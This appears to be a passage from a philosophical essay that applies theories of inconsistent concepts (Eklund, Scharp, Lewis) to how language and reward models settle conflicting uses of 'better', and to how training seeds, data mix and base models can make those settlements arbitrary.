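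To avoid this result, Eklund borrows an idea from David Lewis, who held that a scientific theory defines the new terms in it. In the simplest case, a term refers to whatever makes the theory true. But scientists can refer to real things with terms from false theories, so Lewis allowed a term to refer to whatever comes closest to making its theory true. Similarly, Eklund holds that an inconsistent term refers to whatever comes closest to making its constitutive principles true. Closeness depends on which principles come out true as well as how many, because some matter more than others.

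This explains how people can say true things with an inconsistent word. "Rable" might refer to all tables, which would make its first rule correct, or only to tables that aren't red, which would make its second rule correct. Either way, a brown table is a rable and a red couch is not. Eklund thinks nearly all the sentences we ordinarily use have the same truth value on every acceptable interpretation. For example, "It is better for a sick child to recover than to die" is presumably true on every acceptable interpretation of "better".

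A model that has silently settled on a ranking may or may not have learned what the human word refers to. Suppose people give little weight to the judgment that Z is better than A+, so that the ranking "A+, A, Z" is the closest fit to their usage. A model that learned this ranking would be right, but one that learned "A, A+, Z" would put A and A+ in the wrong order. A reward model could make this mistake if annotators compared A with Z too often. Training doesn't detect such mistakes because it fits the scores to the choices in the data, not to the weight speakers give each principle.

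### When several candidates fit equally well

Sometimes candidates tie for closest. Lewis first held that the term then refers to nothing. He later accepted Bedard's proposal that its reference is indeterminate between the tied candidates, except where the indeterminacy would be too wild. Eklund agrees with the later view and thinks "true" is probably indeterminate in this way.

The three worlds may also produce a tie. If the three judgments have equal weight, the three consistent rankings that each keep two of them fit equally well. Each judgment is false on one of these rankings, so none is determinately true. If a model has settled on "A+, A, Z" and tells a user that A+ is better than Z, its answer is neither determinately true nor determinately false, though the user would probably take it as fact. A fourth candidate keeps all three judgments and gives up transitivity, as Temkin does,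 but it is a serious rival only if transitivity carries little enough weight.

Scharp (2005), in *Truth and Aletheic Paradox*, objects that the closest-fit account doesn't help when two rules are equally important. He adapts an example from Anil Gupta, in which the Higherians have two tests for whether one thing is "up above" another. When they can see both things at once, they go by how they look. Otherwise, they check whether the line between them is parallel to a fixed direction called Standard Up. The tests agree if their country is flat, but conflict almost everywhere if they live on a round planet. Scharp argues that we have no good way to decide which test to give up, and that if we refuse to choose, almost everything the Higherians say about what is up above what will be neither true nor false.

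The objection is weaker for "better", because the principles for that word seem to conflict mainly in unusual cases. Few people ever have to choose between A+ and Z, whereas the Higherians would face conflicts every day.

Gupta's own solution, as Scharp describes it, is to judge what the Higherians say relative to a "frame", which gives one rule priority over another. A sentence is effectively true if it passes the test they are using at the time, whether that is how things look or Standard Up. This would favour a model that reproduces human usage. If people follow one principle when they talk about adding happy people and another when they compare civilisations, a model that switches as they do gives an effectively true answer each time. A model that has settled on one principle would be effectively wrong in one of the two settings. Frames don't help a model that has failed to settle and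 changes its answer when someone swaps the answer options, unless people also change their rules when that happens.

### Replacing the word

Scharp thinks people should stop using inconsistent concepts, at least eventually. He imagines that a man called Troy discovers that one of his favourite concepts is inconsistent, and considers three things Troy could do:

- reinterpret what he said in the past, so that he was using a consistent concept all along;
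- keep the concept but avoid the cases where its rules conflict, for instance by refusing to say whether a red table is a rable;
- replace the concept with one or more consistent ones.

Scharp thinks the first option is too likely to force strange readings of what people have said. The second is useful as a temporary measure, but the troublesome cases can be hard or impossible to identify, and the concept remains defective. He therefore prefers replacement, although he has no general method for choosing the replacement and admits that some inconsistent concepts might be indispensable.

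Scharp, as Eklund explains, proposes replacing "true" with two new words. One keeps the rule for inferring from a sentence that it is true, and the other keeps the rule for inferring a sentence from the claim that it is true. Neither word follows both rules, so the liar paradox doesn't arise, but together they can be used for most of what "true" was used for.

When training fixes a meaning for "better" without anyone noticing, it in effect replaces the word, but nobody has discovered a problem or chosen a solution. The model's word also lacks the new name and explicit rules that Scharp gives his replacements for "true". A developer who later claimed that the model had simply learned what "better" means would be reinterpreting, the first of Troy's options.

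In the same thesis, Scharp holds that sentences containing an inconsistent term are neither true nor false, even in easy cases. If so, neither we nor a model that reproduces our usage can say anything true with "better". A model that has settled on a consistent usage might be able to, but only because it no longer uses our concept.

Eklund is less worried about keeping an inconsistent concept, since it can refer to a well-behaved property. We might replace the concept and still talk about the same property. If he is right, a model that has settled on the closest fit has a new concept, but its word "better" still refers to the same property as ours.

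### If nothing fits

Cowie concludes from the conflict between moral principles that nothing is good. The closest-fit account allows for this, because a term refers to nothing if no candidate comes close enough. But Eklund points out that philosophers who deny that beliefs and desires exist must show that our ordinary theory of the mind is badly wrong, not just false. Similarly, Cowie would need to show that no ranking of populations comes close to satisfying Arrhenius's five conditions. A ranking that satisfied four of them might well be close enough, unless each is as essential to goodness as having no corners is to being round.

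If the error theorist is right, no world is better than any other. A model that ranks either A+ or Z above the other is therefore wrong, however the inconsistency in usage is settled. A model that denied every such comparison would be right each time, even if it did so only because of a bias towards answering "no".

Douglas Patterson takes a more radical view in *Inconsistency theories*, which considers expressions that a person can understand only if she is inclined to accept inconsistent claims. He calls a theory of such expressions "simple" if it treats them as meaningless and "complex" if it treats them as meaningful. He argues that complex theories are incompatible with truth-conditional semantics, which explains what a sentence means by stating the conditions under which it is true. The two might conflict because, if understanding a language consists in knowing truths about when its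 sentences are true, it can't also consist in accepting claims about this that can't all be true.

Eklund reports that Patterson still thinks people understand one another, because they have internalised the same inconsistent theory of their language. They must share the theory, but it doesn't have to be true. On this view, a model that reproduces our contradictions might understand the word "better" more fully than a model that uses it consistently, provided the first model has internalised a theory. But neither the models nor their users would say anything meaningful with the word. Eklund accepts that speakers may have internalised an inconsistent theory, but thinks one can hold this without also claiming that their sentences are meaningless.

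### If some contradictions are true

In *Not so deep inconsistency*, Beall and Priest (2007) defend dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, against an earlier paper by Eklund. They ask why the closest fit has to be consistent, since the law of non-contradiction, which rules out true contradictions, is only one of the principles to be weighed and the others might outweigh it.

Eklund had answered that the law is too entrenched for this to be likely. Beall and Priest consider what "entrenched" could mean. It can't just mean that people firmly believe the law, because a madman may firmly believe he is a saucepan. If it means that people have good reasons for the law, they think those reasons, including Aristotle's, are poor. If it means that giving up the law would disrupt everything else we believe, they reply that we could still reason in the usual way about anything that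 is consistent. They add that allowing contradictions gives a simpler account of truth.

Eklund (2008), in *Reply to Beall and Priest*, accepts that an inconsistent interpretation might fit best. But that interpretation would not satisfy every principle, because a dialetheist has to violate one that is constitutive of "not". He also argues that Priest's case for the principles behind the liar paradox shows at most that they are constitutive, and a principle can be constitutive without being true.

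If the best interpretation of "better" were inconsistent, all three judgments about the worlds could be true, along with transitivity. Z would then be both better than A and not better than A. A model whose answers contradicted each other as people's do would be right each time, while the answers of a model that had become consistent would contradict something true. But this would not help anyone choose between A and Z, because "pick the better one" would recommend both.

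Another of Beall and Priest's objections is especially relevant to language models. They ask how to distinguish what people accept because they understand a word from what everyone happens to believe. Every competent speaker accepts that the world is more than a minute old, but this doesn't seem to be part of what "world" means. Eklund replies that every theory that explains a word's meaning by its role in reasoning faces this problem. He mentions, without endorsing, a solution from Christopher Peacocke, which counts an inference as constitutive of a word's meaning if people find it compelling and don't think it needs further justification.

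This test is hard to apply to a text predictor because its training doesn't separate the meanings of words from widely shared beliefs. The predictor learns that a world is better if everyone in it is better off in the same way it learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia, through adjustments that reduce its prediction error. A principle it has lost could therefore be part of a word's meaning or a widely shared belief.

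### Whether a settled model still understands the word

On Eklund's account, a competent speaker treats the constitutive principles in the right way. She may reject one only if she has a reason, as the logician who studied the liar paradox does.

A settled model may lack such a reason. Training dropped a principle because of the conflict, but the model may have no record of that conflict. If a user asks why red tables aren't rables, a chat model will probably give an explanation, because people usually do when asked, but the explanation may have had nothing to do with the model's verdict.

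A better test removes the conflict. Suppose a tester describes a town where every table is brown. Someone who rejected "every table is a rable" only because of red tables should agree that every table in this town is a rable. If the model still disagrees, it has lost the principle altogether. For "better", the tester could ask a model that ranks A+ above Z whether it is better for a few rich people to lose a little so that many poor people gain a lot. If the model agrees, it may still have the principle that favours Z, but give it less weight than the principles it conflicts with.

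A model that fails this test isn't fully competent with the word. But if its words refer to anything at all, it might still use the word with its ordinary meaning by relying on human speakers, just as people who can't tell elms from beeches rely on other speakers when they say "elm".

### Whether a model's words refer at all

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, because meaning connects words with something outside language. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the history of the words may provide that connection.

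They imagine that ants at a picnic happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke texts the same sentence to a friend. All he knows about Peano comes from a very short article containing that claim, which is false, since Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. Although his only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, his word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

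A model trained on the same article would also get the word from that community. Luke has no experience of Peano either, so the model's lack of it doesn't show that its word fails to refer. Whether the word refers depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's ordinary use of language is some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved this.

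Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words also need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but what she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall, but only if the speaker means tall for his age. They argue that without intentions nothing settles which meaning is right, and that language models lack the intentions required.

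"Good" raises the same difficulty, since a knife that is good for a chef may be bad for a toddler. Mandelkern and Linzen argue against a strong version of the intention requirement, which says that speakers refer to whatever fits their beliefs. On that version, Luke would have referred to Gödel. Their argument doesn't address the case of the bat, where the speaker has to select one of two established meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that relying on the community can replace intentions, but they accept that people can still learn from a model's output. If they are right, a model's "better" has no meaning of its own in any of the three outcomes, though a user will read the word in the human sense.

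A different reply to the sceptics may suit value words better. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Piantadosi and Hill hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. This is plausible for "justice" and "prime number", which nobody learns just by looking at things. But on this view, a model that drops one of the principles connecting "better" with other words has changed the meaning of "better" at least slightly, and a model that reproduces people's usage would be closer to having the human word.

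### What a model inherits from an inconsistent community

Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), draw on Saul Kripke's account of names, in which speakers pass a name along a chain that preserves its reference. Someone late in the chain can be completely wrong about the thing named and still refer to it. If a model belongs to such a chain, silent settlement gives it a new opinion about what is better but doesn't change what its word means. Even a model that has failed to settle might mean by its word what humans mean, though it would apply the word unreliably.

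But the chain for "Peano" leads back to a man, and the chain for "better" has no comparable starting point. If the closest-fit account is right, a model can inherit only what the community's principles determine. When two rankings fit equally well, the model's word is as indeterminate as ours, and when no ranking fits closely enough, there is no reference to inherit. Mandelkern and Linzen note that a model's training data are so diverse that it may belong to many communities at once, which could make its reference more indeterminate. For example, if one community gives more weight to total welfare and another to superb lives, "better" might have a definite closest fit in each community but be indeterminate between the two in the model's use.

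There is also an argument against inheritance. Eklund imagines people who try to make a judgment when it is "true\*", a property slightly different from truth. What a judgment is about depends partly on when people make it, so they would probably be making a different judgment, and making it correctly. By the same reasoning, a model whose verdicts always follow one consistent ranking may be correctly reporting what is "better\*" rather than making mistakes about what is better. This argument is less convincing for a model that learned "better" from people and uses it to answer their questions, because its word is still closely tied to theirs.

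Models can also influence people. *Technohybridism* (2026) raises the question of how a community's use of words changes when the community starts to absorb model output. If enough people adopted the verdicts of settled models, the principles people were disposed to accept would shift, and so would the closest fit. The models' disputed verdicts could then become true because the word's meaning had changed.

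### By rule or by frequency

Inheritance may explain why a model's words refer, but *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that it doesn't explain the internal organisation that makes the model use them as it does. A model that reproduces people's contradictions might have learned their conflicting rules, or only how often people say "yes" in various situations. Text prediction rewards the model for matching those frequencies, and learning the rules is one way to do so.

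Matching the frequencies isn't enough for competence. If some members of a community always call red tables "rables" and the rest never do, a model could match the overall frequency by calling them rables only some of the time, which no member does.

New cases could help to show whether a model has learned the rules or only the frequencies of familiar phrases. A tester could describe an object that never appeared in the training text, such as a table that turns red when someone puts a hot cup on it. People who follow both rules should call it a rable while it is cold and hesitate once it has turned red. A model that has learned the rules should give similar answers, but one that has learned only the frequencies may not. In Krestnikov's experiments, models learned to apply a coherent false rule to new problems, so at least in mathematics they can learn more than the frequencies of particular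 sentences.

Researchers could also look inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports Ellie Pavlick's view that we should decide whether a model's words are connected to the world by studying its internal representations, not by thought experiments alone. For "rable", researchers could try to identify the parts of the network that respond to tables and to the colour red, and then suppress the part that responds to red. If the model has learned both rules, it should start to call red tables rables consistently. If its answers hardly change, or become erratic for tables of every colour, it probably hasn't learned them as separate rules.

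## Whether the resolution a model learns is arbitrary

If a model has settled on one consistent ranking of A, A+ and Z, it has resolved a conflict that people's usage leaves open. Someone who calls its resolution arbitrary could mean either of two things:

- the resolution is accidental, meaning that it would have been different under a change that has no bearing on value, such as shuffling the training examples;
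- the resolution is unsupported, meaning that nothing in people's usage favours it over its rivals.

Suppose people give more weight to the rule that tables are rables than to the rule that red things are not. Then the resolution that best fits their usage is that every table is a rable. A developer trains ten models that differ only in the order of their training examples. Six learn that every table is a rable, and four learn that red tables are not. The six learned the resolution that usage supports, but only by accident, because the order of the examples determined which resolution each model learned.

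Now suppose the two rules have equal weight, and the developer tells annotators to count red tables as rables because furniture dealers need a word for all their tables. All ten models learn this. Shuffling the examples would have made no difference, so the resolution is not accidental. But it is unsupported, because people's usage favours neither answer.

A developer can look for accidental resolutions by training the model again. Finding out whether usage supports a resolution is harder, because someone has to study how much weight speakers give each principle.

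### Equally accurate models that behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on new examples of the kind they were trained on. They compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, which can have many exact solutions. If a developer looks only at accuracy on such examples, which of these models they get is arbitrary.

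Researchers tested models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They trained copies of each model in the same way except for arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that can determine the model's initial settings and the order of its training examples. The copies had similar accuracy on ordinary tests but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one kind of behaviour. Misleading training data alone doesn't explain these differences, because it should have given all the copies the same defect.

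An inconsistent term causes a different problem, like that of the equations *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, which have no common solution. Least squares gives 1.5 as the closest value, or 1.25 if the first equation counts three times. Similarly, fitting scores to enough comparisons of the three worlds gives the same ranking whatever the seed, but that ranking depends on how often annotators compare each pair. When comparisons are scarce, the seed may matter as well.

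Accuracy is a poor guide to either problem. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) describes three Bradley–Terry reward models, trained with different seeds, that chose the preferred answer in 74.32, 74.88 and 74.55 per cent of pairs. It reports very similar figures for other training methods. A developer would have little reason to prefer one of the three models. Yet two models with these scores could in principle disagree on about half of the pairs, if they made their mistakes on different ones.

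### How often each answer appears

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's verdicts depend on the mix of opinions in its training data. They used American opinion survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They trained three base models on eleven sets of answers, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

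The models exaggerated whichever opinion was more common in the example answers. When 60 per cent of the examples were Democratic, Llama 3.1 gave the Democratic answer on 72 per cent of the questions where its answer matched either party's. When 40 per cent were Democratic, it did so on 26 per cent. The probabilities the models gave to each answer were exaggerated too, so the effect did not come only from choosing the most likely answer. The exaggeration largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

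The order of training stages also mattered. After an initial stage on example answers, some copies learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and then from rewards for their own answers. Other copies did these two stages in reverse order. All stages before the last used balanced data. A Llama model that finished with rewards reached 74 per cent agreement with the Democrats when 80 per cent of the answers in the last stage were Democratic. One that finished with pairs reached 77 per cent when only 60 per cent were Democratic. The order of the stages has no bearing on which opinion is right, so this part of the result is accidental.

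It is less clear whether following the more common answer is arbitrary. If most people favour a principle, its frequency in the training text is some evidence about usage. But the principle may also be common because its supporters write more, or because the developer obtained more text from one source than another. The number of people who favour a principle also doesn't show how much weight it has for a speaker drawn to both sides. The survey experiment concerns two groups who disagree, so it can't settle that question.

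### Which cases the developer collects

The possible answers in the same experiment were numbered, and the choice of training questions inadvertently gave one group's answer the higher number on 67 per cent of the religion questions. The models seem to have learned partly to prefer high or low numbers. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse, the effect of training on the models' opinions usually reversed too.

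The habit even spread to a test of common sense, in which "1" was the right answer 51 per cent of the time. Two models trained towards opposite religious groups differed by as much as 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". So part of what looked like a religious outlook was an accidental habit of answering with particular numbers, which nothing in people's use of value words supported.

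### Seeds and base models

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on political parties with three seeds. The standard deviation of the agreement score was typically between 1.2 and 7.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the training stages, which is small compared with the effect of the mix of opinions. But the score combines many questions, so two runs could have the same score and still answer some of them differently.

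In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, then compared the scores they gave to individual answers. The variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size between two answers is a strong preference. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied across models, so the models differed by more than a constant.

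However, the ten models shared one language model, which the researchers kept fixed, and differed only in their final layers. Training ten complete models might have given a different spread. The variances also don't measure how often two of the models ranked a pair of answers in opposite orders, which is what would matter for a ranking of worlds.

Seeds can affect text prediction as well. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions of larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions converged more reliably for common words than for rare ones, and for grammatical words than for content words, such as nouns and adjectives. "Better" is a content word but also very common, so it is hard to say how much predictions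 of it would vary between seeds.

A developer must also choose which base model to turn into a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. Researchers had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

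Ten leading reward models showed a similar pattern. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma models concerned relationships with others, and none concerned individual goals. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models' probabilities, before any preference training. This suggests that the base model can influence a ranking when the preference data do not determine it. A developer who picked Llama because it was cheaper to run could therefore unintentionally get a model that ranks freedom above love. This is not a case of an inconsistent term, though, because a person can value both love and freedom without contradiction.

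### Instructions and written principles

Instructions to annotators can settle a conflict before training starts. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained on helpfulness labels favoured harmful answers far more often than the one trained on harmlessness labels. If the developer chose the standard for a reason, its effect is not accidental, even if ordinary usage supports both standards equally.

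Adding detail to instructions may change a model's decisions less than one would expect. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports on two AI models that labelled content under the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. When the researchers changed how detailed the instructions were, 95 to 96 per cent of each model's decisions stayed the same. The two models usually agreed, but when both had the complete policy, one often considered content safe that the other had labelled "rude". "Rude" is a value word, so whoever applies the policy must partly judge what counts as rude.

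Some developers write down the principles that their models should follow. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tests such documents by giving twelve leading models more than 300,000 scenarios that require a choice between values. Some of the principles contradicted each other, and others were too vague to decide the case. Answers that violated the principles were 5 to 13 times as common when the models disagreed strongly.

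*Mind the Gap* (2026), which discusses this research, adds that the problems appeared even among models trained to follow the same document. When principles conflict, the result depends a lot on the annotators' discretion and the training algorithm. A document meant to resolve the conflicts in ordinary moral language may therefore contain some of the same conflicts, and accidents of training can then determine how a model handles the cases the document leaves open.

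### Why an arbitrary resolution might be dangerous

Arbitrary choices are often harmless, such as tossing a coin to pick between two equally good restaurants. A model's resolution of a moral conflict is more worrying because users can't see it, it affects many people, and the model extends it to cases that no speaker has considered.

A user who asks which of two policies is better and gets a confident reply can't tell that another training run would have produced the opposite answer. If they knew, they would want a second opinion. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) raises a similar concern about medical models, where a patient's result may be "ultimately determined by a random seed".

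One company's model may also give the same verdict to millions of people, which is an unusual scale, and the verdict can spread to other models. Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models trained towards the views of opposing groups and had them answer questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They then trained smaller models on those answers, which contained no opinions. The original models in each pair differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points in their agreement with one of the groups. The smaller models differed in the same direction, by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The effect is small, but a developer who reuses another model's answers to maths problems would not expect any.

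The 62.8-point difference was on survey questions that the training had covered. On questions it had not covered, the two models still differed by 29.2 points, so they had extended what they learned to new cases. A model that had learned to favour larger totals from questions about towns might likewise apply that preference to populations of trillions. Few people have considered such a choice, so human usage may contain nothing that would correct the model.

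### Three replies

People also resolve moral conflicts arbitrarily. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that many people reverse a verdict within about a week, usually without reporting any further thought. It would be odd to demand more of a model than of a human adviser. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* mentions Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's similar view that isolated arbitrary decisions are not inherently wrong.

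But many people may rely on the same model. People's arbitrary judgments differ, so someone who doubts one adviser can ask another. If both advisers use the same model, the second opinion will probably repeat the first. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes deliberate randomness from uncontrolled arbitrariness, and points out that randomness can help prevent such uniform outcomes. A developer could let the verdict vary from user to user, though users would need to know this, or the model would seem unreliable. Competition between models built on different base models also offers some protection. The comparison with people therefore shows that arbitrariness alone is not the problem, but it does not resolve the worry about many people relying on one model.

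A different defence is that any admissible resolution is acceptable. If several rankings tie as the closest fit to people's usage, a model that adopts one of them has made no mistake about the meaning of "better". Similarly, a country has to choose which side of the road to drive on, and it matters much more that all its drivers use the same side than which side it is.

This defence works only if the model's resolution is admissible, and training does not guarantee that. Some of the fits to the three worlds contradicted more of people's judgments than necessary. The comparison with driving is also imperfect, because few people mind which side of the road they drive on, but the million best-off people in A+ would lose nearly all their welfare in Z and so have a strong interest in which world is called better. Even if both answers are permissible, that doesn't entitle the model to present one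 as the only answer. An adviser who admitted having had to pick one would be more honest and no less useful.

The third defence is that the developer may have chosen the resolution openly. If a company announces that its model prioritizes people who are badly off, and every training run follows this rule, the resolution is deliberate. Human usage may still not support it, but users know about it and critics can argue against it.

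Where it applies, this is the strongest defence, but it may not apply often. The conflicts and gaps in written principles show how hard it is to state a choice that settles every case, and many researchers do not state one. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. These papers are not company policies, but if a developer uses their methods without adding a definition, the resolution comes from the comparisons, the base model and the training method, not from a choice the developer made.

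### Steadier verdicts with no better foundation

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a steady verdict is well founded. The researchers trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about 156 moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. A logic program had checked that each dilemma contained two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together. It could not check which duty was more important, because the formal description of the dilemmas could not express that.

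The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the perspective of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then judged the arguments in pairs, choosing the better one. If its choice changed when the two arguments swapped places, the comparison counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that did well in these comparisons.

The researchers tested the model before and after training. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples added to each question.

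| Test | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

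Training more than halved the effect of order, but the model became slightly more willing to accept the assumptions in a user's question and slightly worse at interpreting fables. It sided with the narrator almost as often as before. The four examples made its verdicts even steadier and made it side with the narrator less often, but they also made it much more willing to accept the user's framing.

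The rise from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent is modest, and the model itself judged which replies accepted the framing. When a larger model that took no part in the training judged the replies, the increase was 4.3 percentage points, though the two models often disagreed about individual replies. The researchers trained each version only once, so their margins of error do not cover differences between training runs. Two further versions, trained on artificial dilemmas or with a different way of applying the reward, showed the same split between steadiness and judgment. The tests also rest on moral assumptions, since a user's framing is sometimes correct and a fable can have more than one moral.

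Some of the change was stylistic. After training on the quality of arguments, the model used words like "must" and "should" much more often, and these words had the strongest link with reward of all the features the researchers measured. The training did not improve the model's verdicts on the tests, and its steadiness did not carry over to every task. When it compared arguments written by people, its preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training.

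A test that swaps the options can't show whether a model's resolution is accidental, because it examines only one trained model. Another model trained with a different seed might be just as consistent but give the opposite verdicts, and the only way to find out is to train one.

### Refitting the model

Developers can check for accidental verdicts by repeating part of the training several times. Repeating all the training of a large model would cost too much, but they could refit the reward model and perhaps repeat the later stages of chat training. Each time, they would change the seed and draw a new random sample of the comparisons. They would then ask every version the same questions and compare the answers. The questions should include easy cases, such as whether it is better for a sick child to recover, as well as cases where principles conflict.

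Each version should answer every question several times, with the options in both orders, so that sampling noise and order effects don't look like differences between training runs. For each question, the developer can then calculate the chance that two versions picked at random agree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) discusses a similar measure, called self-consistency, for models that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. If *m* out of *k* versions give one verdict and the rest give the opposite, the chance of agreement is

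(*m*(*m* − 1) + (*k* − *m*)(*k* − *m* − 1)) / (*k*(*k* − 1)).

If ten versions of a model split nine to one on a question, two of them picked at random have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. If they split seven to three, the chance is 53 per cent, only slightly better than a coin toss.

Retraining a model a few times will not reveal every verdict that depends on chance. If one training run in ten would give the opposite verdict, there is a 35 per cent chance that it would not appear in ten runs, and a 4 per cent chance that it would not appear in thirty. The margin of error from a single run is no substitute for retraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which does not concern moral questions, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

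One way to save money is to retrain only the final layers. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours to train their first reward model, but only 7 more to train the ten final layers on top of it. This can miss differences that would appear if the whole model were retrained. Another way is to start with questions that one model answers differently when asked repeatedly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model's verdicts changed more often after edits to a story if its answers to the original question had also varied. The correlation was only between 0.23 and 0.49, however, and nobody has shown that this variation predicts what happens when the model is retrained.

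New seeds and samples can also miss a conflict. If annotators compared A with A+ three times as often as the other pairs, a random sample of their comparisons will have roughly the same proportions, and with enough data every refit will produce the same ranking. The developer should therefore vary the proportions too, for example by giving each pair extra weight in turn. With enough data, changing the weights will make no difference if a set of scores can match people's choices exactly. Weighting also can't supply judgments about a pair that nobody compared, so the developer would need to collect new comparisons for it.

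Refits that disagree can be combined into one model that gives a single answer. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) recommends averaging over seeds to measure a model's biases, which makes sense for finding the typical result. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) go further and correct equally accurate models until they disagree less, partly by checking them against known answers. This is reasonable when there is a correct answer, such as whether a patient turned out to have a disease. For the three worlds, the only answers available are people's conflicting judgments, so the correction would hide the conflict again.

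The developer would do better to publish the verdicts that change between refits, with the number of refits on each side, and describe them as unsettled. Across the four fits to the three worlds, the order of every pair of worlds changed at least once, so all three comparisons would be on the list. A verdict that never changes could still be unsupported by usage, so the developer should ask speakers about those verdicts before describing them as settled.
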